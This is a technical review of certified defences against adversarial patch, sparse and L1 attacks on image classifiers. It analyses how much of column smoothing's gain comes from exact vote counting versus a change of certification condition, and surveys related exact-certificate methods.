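Exact votes added 7.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on MNIST when each band voted for its top class. The threshold, which lets a band abstain or vote for several classes, added another 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 31.0 on MNIST.

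Levine and Feizi attribute the first gain to removing estimation error. But both the counting method and the condition for a certificate change between the first and second rows of the table. Levine and Feizi describe the plurality condition as less strict but do not measure its effect separately.

The conference reviewers of Levine and Feizi's paper disagreed about how much derandomizing mattered. One called it a side effect of having so few copies to classify. Another considered it one of the paper's two main contributions and objected that the evidence for it was only in an appendix.

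### Sampling error is too small to explain the gap

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands, so every vote share is a multiple of 1/32, or about 0.031. Sampling only estimates that share.

With bands of width s = 4, a patch overlaps 8 bands, and the majority-class condition requires more than 24 votes. An image with 25 votes has a true share of 0.781 and needs a lower bound above 0.750 to pass the sampled test. With 10,000 copies, the bound is typically about 0.007 below the true share, leaving a margin of 0.024. The chance of drawing a sample low enough to fail is below one in a million, and the same holds at every other width tested. An image with exactly 24 votes fails the exact test and passes the sampled one at most one time in twenty.

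Under the majority-class condition, exact and sampled votes would certify almost the same images. Voráček points out that with the usual sample sizes, the chance of failing to certify a robust input is exponentially small unless its vote share is close to the threshold. In column smoothing on CIFAR-10, any share that doesn't equal the threshold differs from it by at least 0.031. On MNIST, with 28 bands, this minimum gap is slightly larger.

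Even 1,000 copies, a tenth of the number used, would have been nearly enough. An image one vote above the threshold would still be certified about three times in four, and an image two votes above almost always would be. The 10,000 draws also covered each of the 32 bands about 312 times, so a program that recorded which band produced each vote could have computed the exact shares.

Practically the whole gap must therefore come from the change of condition, provided that both versions used the same trained networks.

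### The gap at each band width

This can be checked using the table, which shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each width when each band votes for its top class. The last column, calculated from the two conditions, gives the vote counts at which a winner can meet the plurality condition but not the majority-class condition.

| Band width s | Exact votes | Sampled votes | Gap (points) | Winner's votes |
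|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.94% | 38.16% | 12.8 | 13 to 21 |
| 2 | 53.40% | 41.98% | 11.4 | 14 to 22 |
| 3 | 56.24% | 47.02% | 9.2 | 16 to 23 |
| 4 | 57.36% | 49.56% | 7.8 | 18 to 24 |
| 5 | 56.00% | 49.58% | 6.4 | 20 to 25 |
| 6 | 55.70% | 50.38% | 5.3 | 22 to 26 |
| 7 | 54.14% | 50.04% | 4.1 | 23 to 27 |
| 8 | 53.02% | 48.94% | 4.1 | 25 to 28 |
| 9 | 50.36% | 47.28% | 3.1 | 27 to 29 |
| 10 | 49.58% | 46.46% | 3.1 | 29 to 30 |
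| 11 | 45.90% | 43.28% | 2.6 | 31 |

At s = 1, the majority-class condition requires 22 votes, but 13 can be enough for the plurality condition if no rival has more than 3. Wider bands overlap the patch more often, so both conditions require more votes for the winner and leave fewer to split among its rivals. The gap shrinks along with the range in the last column, and for most widths the gap is close to one point per possible vote count.

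In the last row, essentially all of the 2.6-point gain comes from a different effect, ties. At s = 11, a patch meets 15 bands and can reduce the winner's lead by 30 votes. Both versions certify a unanimous image. If the vote is 31 to 1, the lead is exactly 30, and the worst attack produces a tie. The exact version certifies the image if the winner has the lower class number, because the smoothed classifier breaks ties that way. The randomized version can't certify it, because a sample can show that the lead is probably close to 30 votes but not that it is at least 30. Scattering of stray votes among several classes can't explain the gain here, since there is only one stray vote.

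Ties probably contribute less at smaller widths. At s = 4, about 26% of the images have the right label but no certificate. If their leads are spread evenly from 0 to 16 votes, about 1.6% of all images have a lead of exactly 16. Half of those would win the tie, which would account for about 0.8 of the 7.8 points.

The paper doesn't say whether the exact and sampled versions used the same trained networks. In Levine and Feizi's released code, one script trains and saves a network, and another loads it to certify images. Top-class voting and random sampling are options for certification, so both versions probably used the same networks. Separate training might shift individual figures by a point or so, but it would be unlikely to favour exact votes at all eleven widths.

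The code offers the sampled option only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes. The gain could be larger on ImageNet, where votes can spread over 1,000 classes. It could be smaller with a better base classifier, which would leave fewer votes for other classes. Salman and colleagues later raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5 points over ResNets of similar size just by switching to vision transformers, a gain nearly as large as the one from exact votes.

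### What sampling could have achieved with the plurality condition

Levine and Feizi could have sampled the votes and kept the plurality condition, but they would have had to bound the rivals' shares as well. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains why two well-known methods for bounding all the shares at once are unsuitable. Goodman's method requires an expected count of at least 5 for every class, and Sison and Glaz's method guarantees its confidence level only approximately. Goodman's requirement would often fail here, because a class that none of the 32 bands votes for never appears in the sample. Clopper-Pearson bounds with α divided among the ten classes avoid both problems.

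In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 image at s = 4, the winner has 22 votes and the runner-up has 5. The lead of 17 votes is 0.531 as a share, which is 0.031 above the threshold of 0.500. With 10,000 copies and α/10 for each class, the lower bound is typically 0.012 below the winner's share and the upper bound 0.009 above the runner-up's. Together they reduce the lead by 0.021, which typically leaves it above the threshold. With sampling variation, about nine in ten such images would get a certificate. Bounding only the winner and the most-observed rival, at α/2 each, would raise that to about 98%. Images with a lead of 18 or more votes would almost always be certified.

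The choice of bound matters here because Hoeffding's inequality, which does not tighten when the shares are lopsided, would subtract 0.033 from the lead and reject more than half of the images whose lead is 17.

If about 1.6% of all images have a lead of 17, using Clopper-Pearson bounds for all ten classes would lose 0.1 to 0.2 points. Sampling would also lose the 0.8 points from ties. A sampled plurality certificate would then have reached about 56% at s = 4, while Levine and Feizi got 57.4% from exact votes and 49.6% from sampled ones. By this estimate, nearly 7 of the 7.8 points gained come from dropping the majority-class condition, and almost none come from removing sampling error.

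*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) describes a more cautious way to certify with a runner-up. It allots α/2 each to the winner and the runner-up if the first sample identifies the runner-up with statistical significance, and otherwise uses the majority-class bound. A first sample of 1,000 copies, ten times the usual number, was enough to identify a runner-up in about 30% of cases. For column smoothing, this method would probably lose much of the gain, because rivals with only a few bands each will often have equal shares. The bound on the most-observed rival doesn't require identifying the true runner-up.

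### A comparison with only two classes

Exact votes can also bring a large gain when the condition stays the same. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) studied two-class problems, where the plurality and majority-class conditions coincide. Their base classifier adds up the outputs of many decision stumps, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. This simple structure let them compute the classifier's vote shares under random noise without sampling.

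In a test with Gaussian noise on telling handwritten 1s from 5s, using exact vote shares raised the average certified distance by 33.1% over estimating the shares from 100,000 noisy copies. With only two classes, the votes against the top class all go to the other one, so a better condition would not help, and this gain comes from removing sampling error.

The effect is much larger than in column smoothing because the Gaussian certificate has no upper limit, so using any finite sample reduces the certificate when the vote is nearly unanimous.

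Horváth and colleagues also certify against attacks measured by the sum of the changes to all the features. For these they use uniform noise between −λ and λ, and the certified size is 2λ(p − 1/2), where p is the winner's vote share. Like the ablation certificate, this one rises linearly with p and has a ceiling. A unanimous sample of only 1,000 copies comes within 1.4% of that ceiling, so sampling error reduces the certified size only slightly near the top of the range, as it does for ablation.

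### Why abstaining helps so much on MNIST

The largest gain in Levine and Feizi's comparison, 31 points on MNIST, came from the threshold, which lets the classifier abstain on blank bands. The next table shows how the effect depends on band width. All votes are exact, and clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Band width s | Top class only, certified (clean) | Threshold θ = 0.3, certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
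| 1 | 14.78% (50.04%) | 47.82% (93.22%) |
| 2 | 19.22% (72.80%) | 53.22% (96.78%) |
| 4 | 19.86% (85.46%) | 32.98% (97.92%) |
| 6 | 22.20% (95.42%) | 21.52% (98.30%) |
| 8 | 18.90% (97.90%) | 11.52% (98.68%) |

MNIST digits fit inside a 20 by 20 pixel square in a 28 by 28 image, so at least eight columns of every image are blank. A blank band contains little information about the digit, so the network's scores for it should be close to the digits' frequencies in the training set, about 0.1 each. With a threshold of 0.3, the band abstains because no score is high enough. Without a threshold, it has to vote, and blank bands will tend to vote for the same digit in every image.

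These forced votes make it very hard to certify any other digit. If a digit is D columns wide, D + s − 1 bands show some part of it and the remaining 29 − D − s are blank. Suppose that every band showing part of the digit votes correctly and every blank band votes for one wrong class. The lead is then

(D + s − 1) − (29 − D − s) = 2D + 2s − 30.

A 5 by 5 patch can reduce the lead by 2(s + 4) = 2s + 8 votes, so the digit must be at least 19 columns wide, whatever the band width. Most handwritten digits are taller than they are wide, and are narrower than this. When the blank bands abstain, the lead can reach D + s − 1, and a digit needs to be only s + 9 columns wide, or 11 columns at s = 2.

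Blank bands help the digit they vote for by adding to its lead. That digit makes up about a tenth of the dataset, so its images could account for around half of the 22.20% that Levine and Feizi certified without a threshold.

Their results for blocks of 1 to 3 pixels show the same behaviour in an extreme form. Without a threshold, clean and certified accuracy were both 10.80%, the score a network would get by giving every block the same label. With a threshold, clean accuracy was 9.76% and certified accuracy was zero. Presumably every block abstained, all ten classes tied at zero votes, and the tie-breaking rule returned the digit 0 for every image.

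Abstaining can lower certified accuracy when the bands are wide. At s = 8, a digit whose blank bands abstain must be at least 17 columns wide to be certified, so a narrow digit such as a 1 cannot get enough votes. This would explain why the threshold lowers certified accuracy from 18.90% to 11.52% at that band width. CIFAR-10 photographs rarely have blank margins, and the threshold changed their certified accuracy by less than one percentage point at every band width.

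The gain from abstaining doesn't depend on exact votes either. At s = 2, the majority-class condition requires 21 of the 28 votes, and if blank bands abstain, only a digit that fills all 20 columns can get that many. The plurality condition has no such requirement, and bounds on the winner and the most-observed rival remain valid when bands abstain. The same rough calculation as for CIFAR-10 suggests that 10,000 sampled copies would have certified about 51% of MNIST images at s = 2 with the threshold, while exact votes certified 53.22%.

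## When vote shares can be computed exactly

Classifying every copy is easy for column smoothing but impossible for randomized ablation. Several other methods avoid sampling in one of two ways. Some change the ablation or the noise so that few distinct copies remain. Others keep too many copies to classify individually but use a base classifier simple enough that a formula gives the exact vote shares.

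### How far listing every copy can go

With scattered pixels, the number of copies grows rapidly as more pixels are retained. An MNIST image has 784 copies with one retained pixel, 306,936 with two and 80 million with three. Even with five retained pixels, randomized ablation labelled only about a third of the digits correctly, so the settings that a computer can enumerate are too inaccurate to be useful.

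Blocks of pixels grow more slowly. In an appendix to their patch paper, Levine and Feizi tested copies that retain several separate blocks, which let the base classifier compare distant parts of a digit. They divided the 28 by 28 image into a fixed grid of 49 blocks, each 4 pixels on a side, and classified every possible choice of two, three or four blocks. A 5 by 5 patch touches exactly four blocks of this grid wherever it lies. If each copy retains b blocks, then

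Δ = 1 − C(45, b) / C(49, b),

which is the formula for scattered pixels with blocks in place of pixels. The table gives the best certified accuracy over the thresholds tested. The first row is ordinary block smoothing, which allows the block to start at any pixel.

| Retained blocks (4 by 4) | Copies | Δ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 0.082 | 87.30% | 38.06% |
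| 2 | 1,176 | 0.158 | 92.32% | 43.40% |
| 3 | 18,424 | 0.230 | 94.98% | 41.40% |
| 4 | 211,876 | 0.297 | 96.26% | 38.26% |

Adding a second block raised certified accuracy by 5.3 points to 43.40%. This is close to the 44.04% that Levine and Feizi got from the best single block, which was 8 by 8 and showed the base classifier twice as many pixels. Further blocks kept improving clean accuracy, but each one also made the patch more likely to be visible. With four blocks, the exact count takes twice as many copies as Cohen and colleagues' usual sample of 100,000, and certified accuracy falls back to its one-block level. The method's best setting needed only 1,176 copies, so the computation required for enumeration did not limit its performance.

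Adding columns reduced the share of digits certified, from 47.82% with a single column one pixel wide to 39.18% with two such columns (378 copies) and 9.36% with three (3,276 copies). Three columns did so poorly because Δ had risen to 0.46, and even a unanimous vote was barely enough to certify a digit.

Bands and blocks also depend on the attacked pixels lying close together. With bands 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, each altered pixel is visible in 4 of the 32 copies, so four scattered pixels can affect half of the votes. The shape of a patch matters for the same reason. *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) compared defences against every rectangle of exactly 24 pixels. Column smoothing's certified accuracy ranged from 72.68% for the most favourable shape to zero for the least favourable. A patch one pixel wide and 24 tall overlaps 4 bands,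 but turned on its side, it overlaps 27.

### Sampling without replacement

When the copies are too many to classify comfortably but not astronomically many, an experimenter can sample without replacement, so that no copy comes up twice. If n of the N possible copies have been classified, the standard error of a vote share is smaller than in an ordinary sample by the factor

√((N − n) / (N − 1)).

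This factor is almost 1 for a small sample and reaches zero when n equals N, because the sample is then an exact count. When sampling without replacement, the winner's votes follow the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial. Inverting it as Clopper and Pearson inverted the binomial gives a valid lower bound.

The table applies the formula to the four-block method on MNIST, for a class with a true vote share of 80%. Errors are in percentage points.

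| Copies classified | Standard error, repeats allowed | Standard error, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 200,000 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 211,876 (all) | 0.09 | 0 |

Sampling copies without replacement helps little until the sample covers a large part of them, and by then counting the rest takes little more computation. It doesn't help randomized ablation, which has so many copies that 100,000 draws will practically never repeat one.

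Avoiding repeats does allow another kind of early stopping, with no failure probability. The experimenter counts every copy not yet classified as a vote for the strongest rival, and stops if the winner's lead is still large enough for the certificate. In block smoothing on CIFAR-10 with 12 by 12 blocks, for example, a 5 by 5 patch can affect 256 of the 1,024 copies, so the winner needs a lead of more than 512 votes. If the first 769 copies all vote for the same class, the other 255 can reduce its lead only to 514, so the experimenter can stop. This saves at most a quarter of the work.

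Accepting a small failure probability reduces the number of copies needed far more. With α = 0.001 and a candidate class chosen beforehand, 24 unanimous copies sampled without repeats are enough to show that the class's share exceeds the majority-class threshold of 0.75. Sampling with repeats allowed takes 25, so almost all of the saving comes from tolerating a rare error.

### Linear models against flipped training labels

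A formula can replace the count if the base classifier is simple enough, as with the decision stumps that Horváth and colleagues used. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) does something similar with linear models, for an attack on the training data.

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes some of the labels that a model learns from. For example, someone could report legitimate emails as spam until a filter starts blocking them. To defend against this attack with smoothing, Rosenfeld and colleagues randomize the training labels instead of the image. Each copy is a whole training set in which each label has been flipped with probability q. The base classifier is the process of training on that copy and then labelling the test image. With 1,800 training images there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible copies, and classifying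 each one would normally require training a new model.

Least-squares regression removes the need to retrain. Its score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, and the weights depend only on the images. For two classes numbered 0 and 1, the model chooses class 1 if the score is at least 1/2. The vote share of class 1 is then the probability that the score is at least 1/2 when the labels are independent coin tosses.

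Rosenfeld and colleagues don't compute this probability exactly, which would be difficult with so many unequal weights. They bound it with the Chernoff inequality. For every positive t, the probability that the score is at most 1/2 is no larger than

e^(t/2) × E[e^(−t w₁y₁)] × … × E[e^(−t wₙyₙ)].

Each expected value has only two terms, because a label is either flipped or not. A standard numerical search finds the t that minimizes the product. The resulting bound on the vote share holds with certainty and requires no random sampling, but the true share may be somewhat better.

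If p is the lower bound on the winner's share, their simplest certificate covers r flipped labels as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

They tested it on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs with 900 training images of each. Against an undefended model, an attacker could change more than 99% of the test predictions by flipping at most 23 labels. The smoothed model correctly classified and certified 81.3% of the test images at 23 flips. Its certified accuracy fell below 50% only at more than four times as many flips.

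Sampling could not have produced this result. The best flipping probability was q = 0.0001, so about five copies in six are identical to the original training set. At that setting, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the losing class has a vote share below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. A tighter certificate in the same paper would need a share of around 10⁻⁹². These numbers are so small that Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library to calculate them. A unanimous sample of 100,000 copies would show only that the share is below about 0.00007.

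Besides a linear model, the method requires image features that were not learned from labels the attacker could have changed, because the guarantee assumes that the weights stay fixed. For Dogfish, the features came from a network trained on ImageNet with every dog and fish removed. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used a network trained without labels, and certified half of the test images against 175 flips among 50,000 labels. They also used the method to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the average of their word vectors. Accuracy without an attack was about 79%, and as with Dogfish, less label noise gave larger certificates.

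### Decision trees

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) computed exact vote shares for a decision tree in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Their inputs are strings of bits, and the noise flips each bit with a fixed probability.

Suppose the noise keeps each bit with probability 0.8 and flips it otherwise. A small tree tests bit 1 and returns class 1 if the bit is set. If not, it tests bit 2 and returns class 1 if that bit is set, or class 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0), a noisy copy stops at the first test with probability 0.8. It reaches the second test with probability 0.2, and bit 2 is then set with probability 0.2. The vote share of class 1 is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

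In a larger tree, the share at each node is also the average of the shares at its two branches, weighted by the chance that a noisy copy takes each branch. One pass from the leaves to the root gives the exact vote share, even though an input of 1,024 bits has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible noisy copies.

The calculation requires that no bit appears more than once in the tree. If a path tested the same bit twice, the second test would always agree with the first, and multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong. The same restriction makes it possible to find the worst attack exactly. Changing a bit affects only one node, so changes in one branch don't affect the other. An algorithm can try every way of dividing r changes between the left and right branches and keep the most damaging one. In the small tree, changing bit 1 lowers the share of class 1 from 0.84 to 0.36, while changing bit 2 raises it to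 0.96.

Lee and colleagues applied this to predicting a biophysical property of 1,513 molecules, each described by 1,024 bits that record whether particular chemical substructures are present. An attacker could always reverse an ordinary decision tree's prediction by changing a single bit. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust, but it is limited to binary inputs and two classes.

The experiment also shows how conservative general certificates can be. Lee and colleagues found that the exact result of the worst attack differed from the bound that holds for every possible base classifier by an average of 0.358 for one changed bit and 0.402 for two. Computing vote shares exactly doesn't remove this difference, because the general bound still has to hold for the worst possible classifier.

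They found a similar gap for a neural network on MNIST images reduced to black and white. Their general certificate covered 77.4% of the images against two altered pixels. An exhaustive search through every change of up to two pixels showed that 92.6% of the images were safe.

### Noise with a single random number

Simple base classifiers limit accuracy on photographs. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, kept the deep network and changed the noise instead. Their defence is for L1 attacks, which are limited by the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attack of size 4 can change four colour values from one extreme to the other, or 1,020 of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

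The earlier defence added independent uniform noise between −λ and λ to every value in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are far too many possible noisy copies to enumerate, even if the noise on each value can take only a few hundred levels.

Levine and Feizi use what they call splitting noise. For each value in the image, they draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and 2λ. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the value is replaced by the midpoint of the part that contains it. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.7 if the threshold is 0.4, because 0.7 is the midpoint between 0.4 and 1. It becomes 0.4 if the threshold is 0.8. A threshold above 1 doesn't split the range, so the value becomes 0.5 whatever it was before. (This is the rule for λ of at least one half; smaller λ requires several splits.)

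The certificate follows from three observations.

1. Changing a value from 0.6 to 0.65 makes a difference only if the threshold falls between those two numbers, which has probability 0.05/2λ.
2. By the union bound, an attack whose changes add up to ρ alters a noisy copy with probability at most ρ/2λ.
3. Every vote share therefore changes by at most Δ = ρ/2λ, and the plurality condition applies as usual.

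The union bound holds however the thresholds depend on one another, so one random number can set them all. Levine and Feizi fix an offset for each image value when they train the network, then add the same random number to every offset, wrapping around at 2λ. Image values have only 256 levels, so this number needs only 255 × 2λ settings. At the highest noise level they tested, that makes 3,091 copies of the image, and the network can classify every one.

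Without the offsets, all the thresholds would be equal and would exceed 1 together, so at the highest noise level about 92% of the copies would be uniformly grey. With the offsets, about 92% of the values within each copy are grey, and the rest still carry information. The exact choice of offsets hardly matters. Three random seeds gave best certified accuracies within 0.65 points of one another.

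Ordinary additive noise can't be coordinated like this. Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.8 and 0.2, and the noise adds the same random amount to both. The difference between them stays at 0.6 in every copy. An attack that changes the pixels to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the difference to 0.2 in every copy. A base classifier that checks whether the difference exceeds 0.4 then changes its answer on all the copies, although the certificate for independent noise allows a change on at most 40% of them.

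The table compares the two defences on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the best certified accuracy over all the noise levels and two training methods.

| Attack size | Additive noise, 100,000 samples | Splitting noise, exact votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.09% | 72.25% |
| 1 | 60.36% | 63.07% |
| 2 | 47.08% | 51.33% |
| 4 | 27.12% | 36.46% |

To find out where the gain came from, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds and sampled votes. At high noise levels, this version achieved most of the improvement without exact votes. They explain that under strong additive noise, the network has to learn to ignore a wide range of values that carry no information about the original, while with splitting noise it has to ignore only a single grey value, 0.5. Putting a denoising network in front of the classifier didn't remove the disadvantage of additive noise.

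At intermediate noise levels, the two sampled methods performed about equally, and the exact method did better than both. Levine and Feizi attribute this gain to the removal of estimation error. As with column smoothing, however, only the sampled versions used the majority-class condition. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, sampling error lowers a vote share by at most about 0.005. At a typical intermediate noise level, this reduces the certified size by about 0.03, which is very small compared with the sizes of interest, 0.5 to 4. Most of the gain must again come from the change of condition, or possibly from training the network on coordinated noise. On ImageNet, switching from sampled to exact votes helped less, particularly at high noise.

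Levine and Feizi did not settle whether the approach extends to other ways of measuring an attack. For Euclidean distance, they described a concurrent method by Kao and colleagues whose running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This method can smooth only a low-dimensional layer inside the network, and Kao and colleagues thought it unlikely to work on ImageNet.

### Giving each pixel to one submodel

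Unlike these methods, Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partition aggregation gives a deep network exact certificates against sparse attacks, which were the original target of randomized ablation. It divides the input's features into T disjoint groups and trains a separate submodel on each group. Each submodel then casts one vote for an input's class, using only the features in its group.

An altered feature can affect only one submodel, so an attack on ρ features changes at most ρ of the T votes. In the notation used for ablation, Δ = ρ/T, and counting the votes exactly takes only T runs. The idea comes from deep partition aggregation, an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi that divides the training examples, rather than the features, among submodels.

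Because each submodel is also trained only on its own features, the certificate covers changes to the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and at test time, but these changes affect only one submodel.

Dividing the pixels among submodels can let an attacker affect a larger share of the votes than random subsets would. If 17 submodels share the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each gets about 46, roughly as many as Levine and Feizi retained in their best setting. An attacker who alters eight pixels can choose each from a different group and reach 8 of the 17 submodels, so Δ = 8/17 ≈ 0.47. For random subsets of 45 pixels, Δ is 0.378. These subsets contain about 0.46 attacked pixels on average, but some contain two or more,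 so more subsets contain none than if each held at most one.

The difference shrinks as the groups get smaller. With 60 groups of about 13 pixels, eight altered pixels give Δ = 0.133, compared with 0.126 for random subsets of that size. Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best median on MNIST with 60 groups, and on CIFAR-10 with 115 groups of about 9 pixels each. Such small groups probably work because each submodel always receives the same pixels, while the network in randomized ablation must handle every possible selection. On CIFAR-10, giving each submodel evenly spaced pixels from the whole image raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points over dividing the pixels at random.

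Letting the groups overlap would make the method more like one that uses random subsets, but finding the largest valid certificate is then NP-hard in general. With a fixed list of overlapping groups, the difficulty comes from searching for the set of features that affects the most damaging combination of submodels, rather than from the number of copies. Randomized ablation avoids this search because every set of ρ pixels affects the same number of copies.

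#### Run-off voting

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a two-round vote, adapted from work by Rezaei and colleagues on poisoned training data. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every submodel votes for whichever of those two it scores higher, even if it first voted for a third class.

In their example, four submodels vote for classes 2, 0, 0 and 1. Class 0 has two votes and each rival has one, so changing one vote could give a rival the lead, and the certificate under plurality voting covers no altered features. In a run-off between classes 0 and 1, the submodel that voted for class 2 prefers class 0, which wins by 3 to 1. To change the result, an attacker must either reverse the second round or push class 0 out of the top two in the first. An attacker who changes only one submodel can do neither, so the certificate covers one altered feature.

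#### Results against randomized ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with Levine and Feizi's original certificate for randomized ablation and with the tighter one by Jia and colleagues. The table gives the median number of altered features that each method certified, counting misclassified inputs as failures.

| Dataset | Partition, plurality | Partition, run-off | Ablation, original | Ablation, tighter certificate |
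|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| MNIST | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Weather | 4 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Ames | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |

On MNIST, the partition led only with run-off voting. With plurality voting, it certified a median of 9 pixels from exact votes, while the better version of ablation certified 10 from samples, so exact votes didn't make up for the larger overlap and the other differences between the two methods. On CIFAR-10, the partition led with either voting rule.

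The larger medians came with some loss of accuracy. On MNIST, the partition classified 87.2% of digits correctly at its best median of 12, compared with 93.1% for ablation at a median of 10. But with settings that also gave a median of 10, the partition classified 96.1% correctly. On CIFAR-10 at a median of 10, the partition classified 75.0% of images correctly and ablation 64.7%.

Ablation improved considerably between its two versions without computing vote shares exactly. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, the tighter certificate worked best with 25 retained pixels on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi had chosen 45 and 75 under the majority-class condition, which penalises retaining few pixels.

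The Weather and Ames datasets are tables of measurements, not images. Weather has 128 features, such as date and latitude, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. Ames has 352 features of houses, and the predicted price must be within 15% of the true price. Part of the partition's advantage over ablation on these datasets comes from the choice of model. The partition used gradient-boosted decision trees, which usually do well on tables, while ablation had to use linear models because its training method doesn't suit trees. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the partition still did better than ablation when both used linear models.

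The certificate depends only on how many pixels are altered, so it also covers patches of any shape. With 180 submodels on CIFAR-10, the partition certified 41.6% of images against any 24 altered pixels. Column smoothing certified 72.68% against a tall, narrow patch but none against a wide one, while the partition's 41.6% applies to both. Against 5 by 5 patches, the partition certified 40.95% and column smoothing 57.69%.

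### Sparse certificates without a vote

Box-NN, which Pal, Vidal and Sulam introduced in 2024, gives exact certificates against sparse attacks without voting. It represents each class by a set of boxes, each giving a range of allowed values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range, and the classifier returns the class of the nearest box.

Altering ρ pixels changes each of these distances by at most ρ, so the label cannot change if the nearest box of every other class is more than 2ρ further away than the nearest box of the winning class. This condition has the same form as the plurality condition, with distances in place of vote shares. Computing the distances once gives the certificate, but the boxes have to describe the classes well enough to replace a neural network.

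## Choosing between exact and sampled votes

An exact certificate and a sampled one can give the same attack size for the same image, but their guarantees differ in how often they may be wrong and in which classifier they apply to.

### What the failure probability allows

CERTIFY's failure probability applies to each input separately. At α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 inputs may produce up to 10 false certificates on average. At α = 0.05, which Levine and Feizi used for randomized ablation, the limit is 500. The real numbers are probably much lower, because only inputs with vote shares just below the threshold have a realistic chance of a false certificate. An MNIST digit needs a share above 0.878 to be certified against 8 altered pixels, and with 10,000 copies, a digit whose true share is 0.86 will almost never pass.

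However, α is not the chance that a certificate already issued is false. Voráček points out that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about any individual estimate after the fact. If none of the 10,000 inputs were robust, CERTIFY could issue up to 10 certificates on average, and all of them would be false. Rerunning CERTIFY until it gives the desired answer also invalidates the guarantee. If each run had a 0.001 chance of producing a false certificate, 700 runs would produce at least one about half the time.

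A user who can't accept 10 false certificates in 10,000 can lower α. At α = 0.000001, the expected number is at most 0.01, and keeping the same estimation error takes only about twice as many copies. An exact certificate has no failure probability, and recomputing it gives the same result.

### The label at prediction time

A sampled certificate describes the result of a full count, but PREDICT draws a new sample each time it runs. It can therefore return a label for an image on one run and abstain on the next. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on clean MNIST digits, PREDICT abstained on 0.45% of images with 45 retained pixels and on 5.65% with five.

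To guard against an attacker who tries to force abstentions, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller distance, within which the winner keeps a clear margin. With ablation, this can be done by certifying one or two fewer pixels. If an MNIST digit is certified against 8 pixels under the majority-class condition, the winner's share is above 0.878. An attack on 7 pixels can lower that share by at most 0.340, so the winner still leads by at least 0.076. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains only if the observed lead is below about 0.033, so it will almost never abstain. With 1,000 copies the threshold is about 0.104, so in the worst case it would abstain about four times in five. On ImageNet, each pixel changes Δ by less, so keeping a similar margin means certifying two fewer pixels.

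By the union bound, the chance that the certificate or one later prediction is wrong is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. The certificate and the prediction also both depend on a trustworthy source of random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) show in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that tampering with that source can make robustness estimates wrong.

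Column smoothing has none of these problems, because its theorem applies to the exact classifier that the system runs. If an image is certified, the system will return the same label for every version of it with a permitted patch.

### What exact votes leave open

The certificate still covers only the assumed attack, so a column certificate against one 5 by 5 patch gives no guarantee against two such patches. Levine and Feizi warn that provable guarantees may make users overconfident about machine learning systems in general.

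Exact counting also does not restore the clean accuracy lost by hiding most of the image, about nine percentage points for columns on CIFAR-10.

Both kinds of certificate also depend on proofs that hold for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. For smoothing with continuous noise, this rounding can make a certificate badly wrong.

### Rounding errors in noisy copies

Graphics cards commonly store numbers to about seven significant decimal digits, so the sum of a pixel value and random noise is rounded. The set of possible rounded sums depends on the original pixel value, so a noisy copy can contain information about the image it came from.

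Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, illustrate this with an 8-bit number format in which −4.5 and −4.25 are neighbours. Adding each to 6.5 gives 2 and 2.25. The format can also store 2.125, but no noise value turns 6.5 into it, so a noisy value of 2.125 proves that the original was not 6.5.

They used the same effect in ordinary arithmetic to construct a classifier with a false certificate. The classifier takes a noisy pixel value, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the original value. Practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of a pixel with brightness 210/255 passed this test, compared with 46% for a black pixel. With σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certified class 1 within a distance of 1.26 of the first pixel, although the black pixel is 0.82 away and belongs to class 0.

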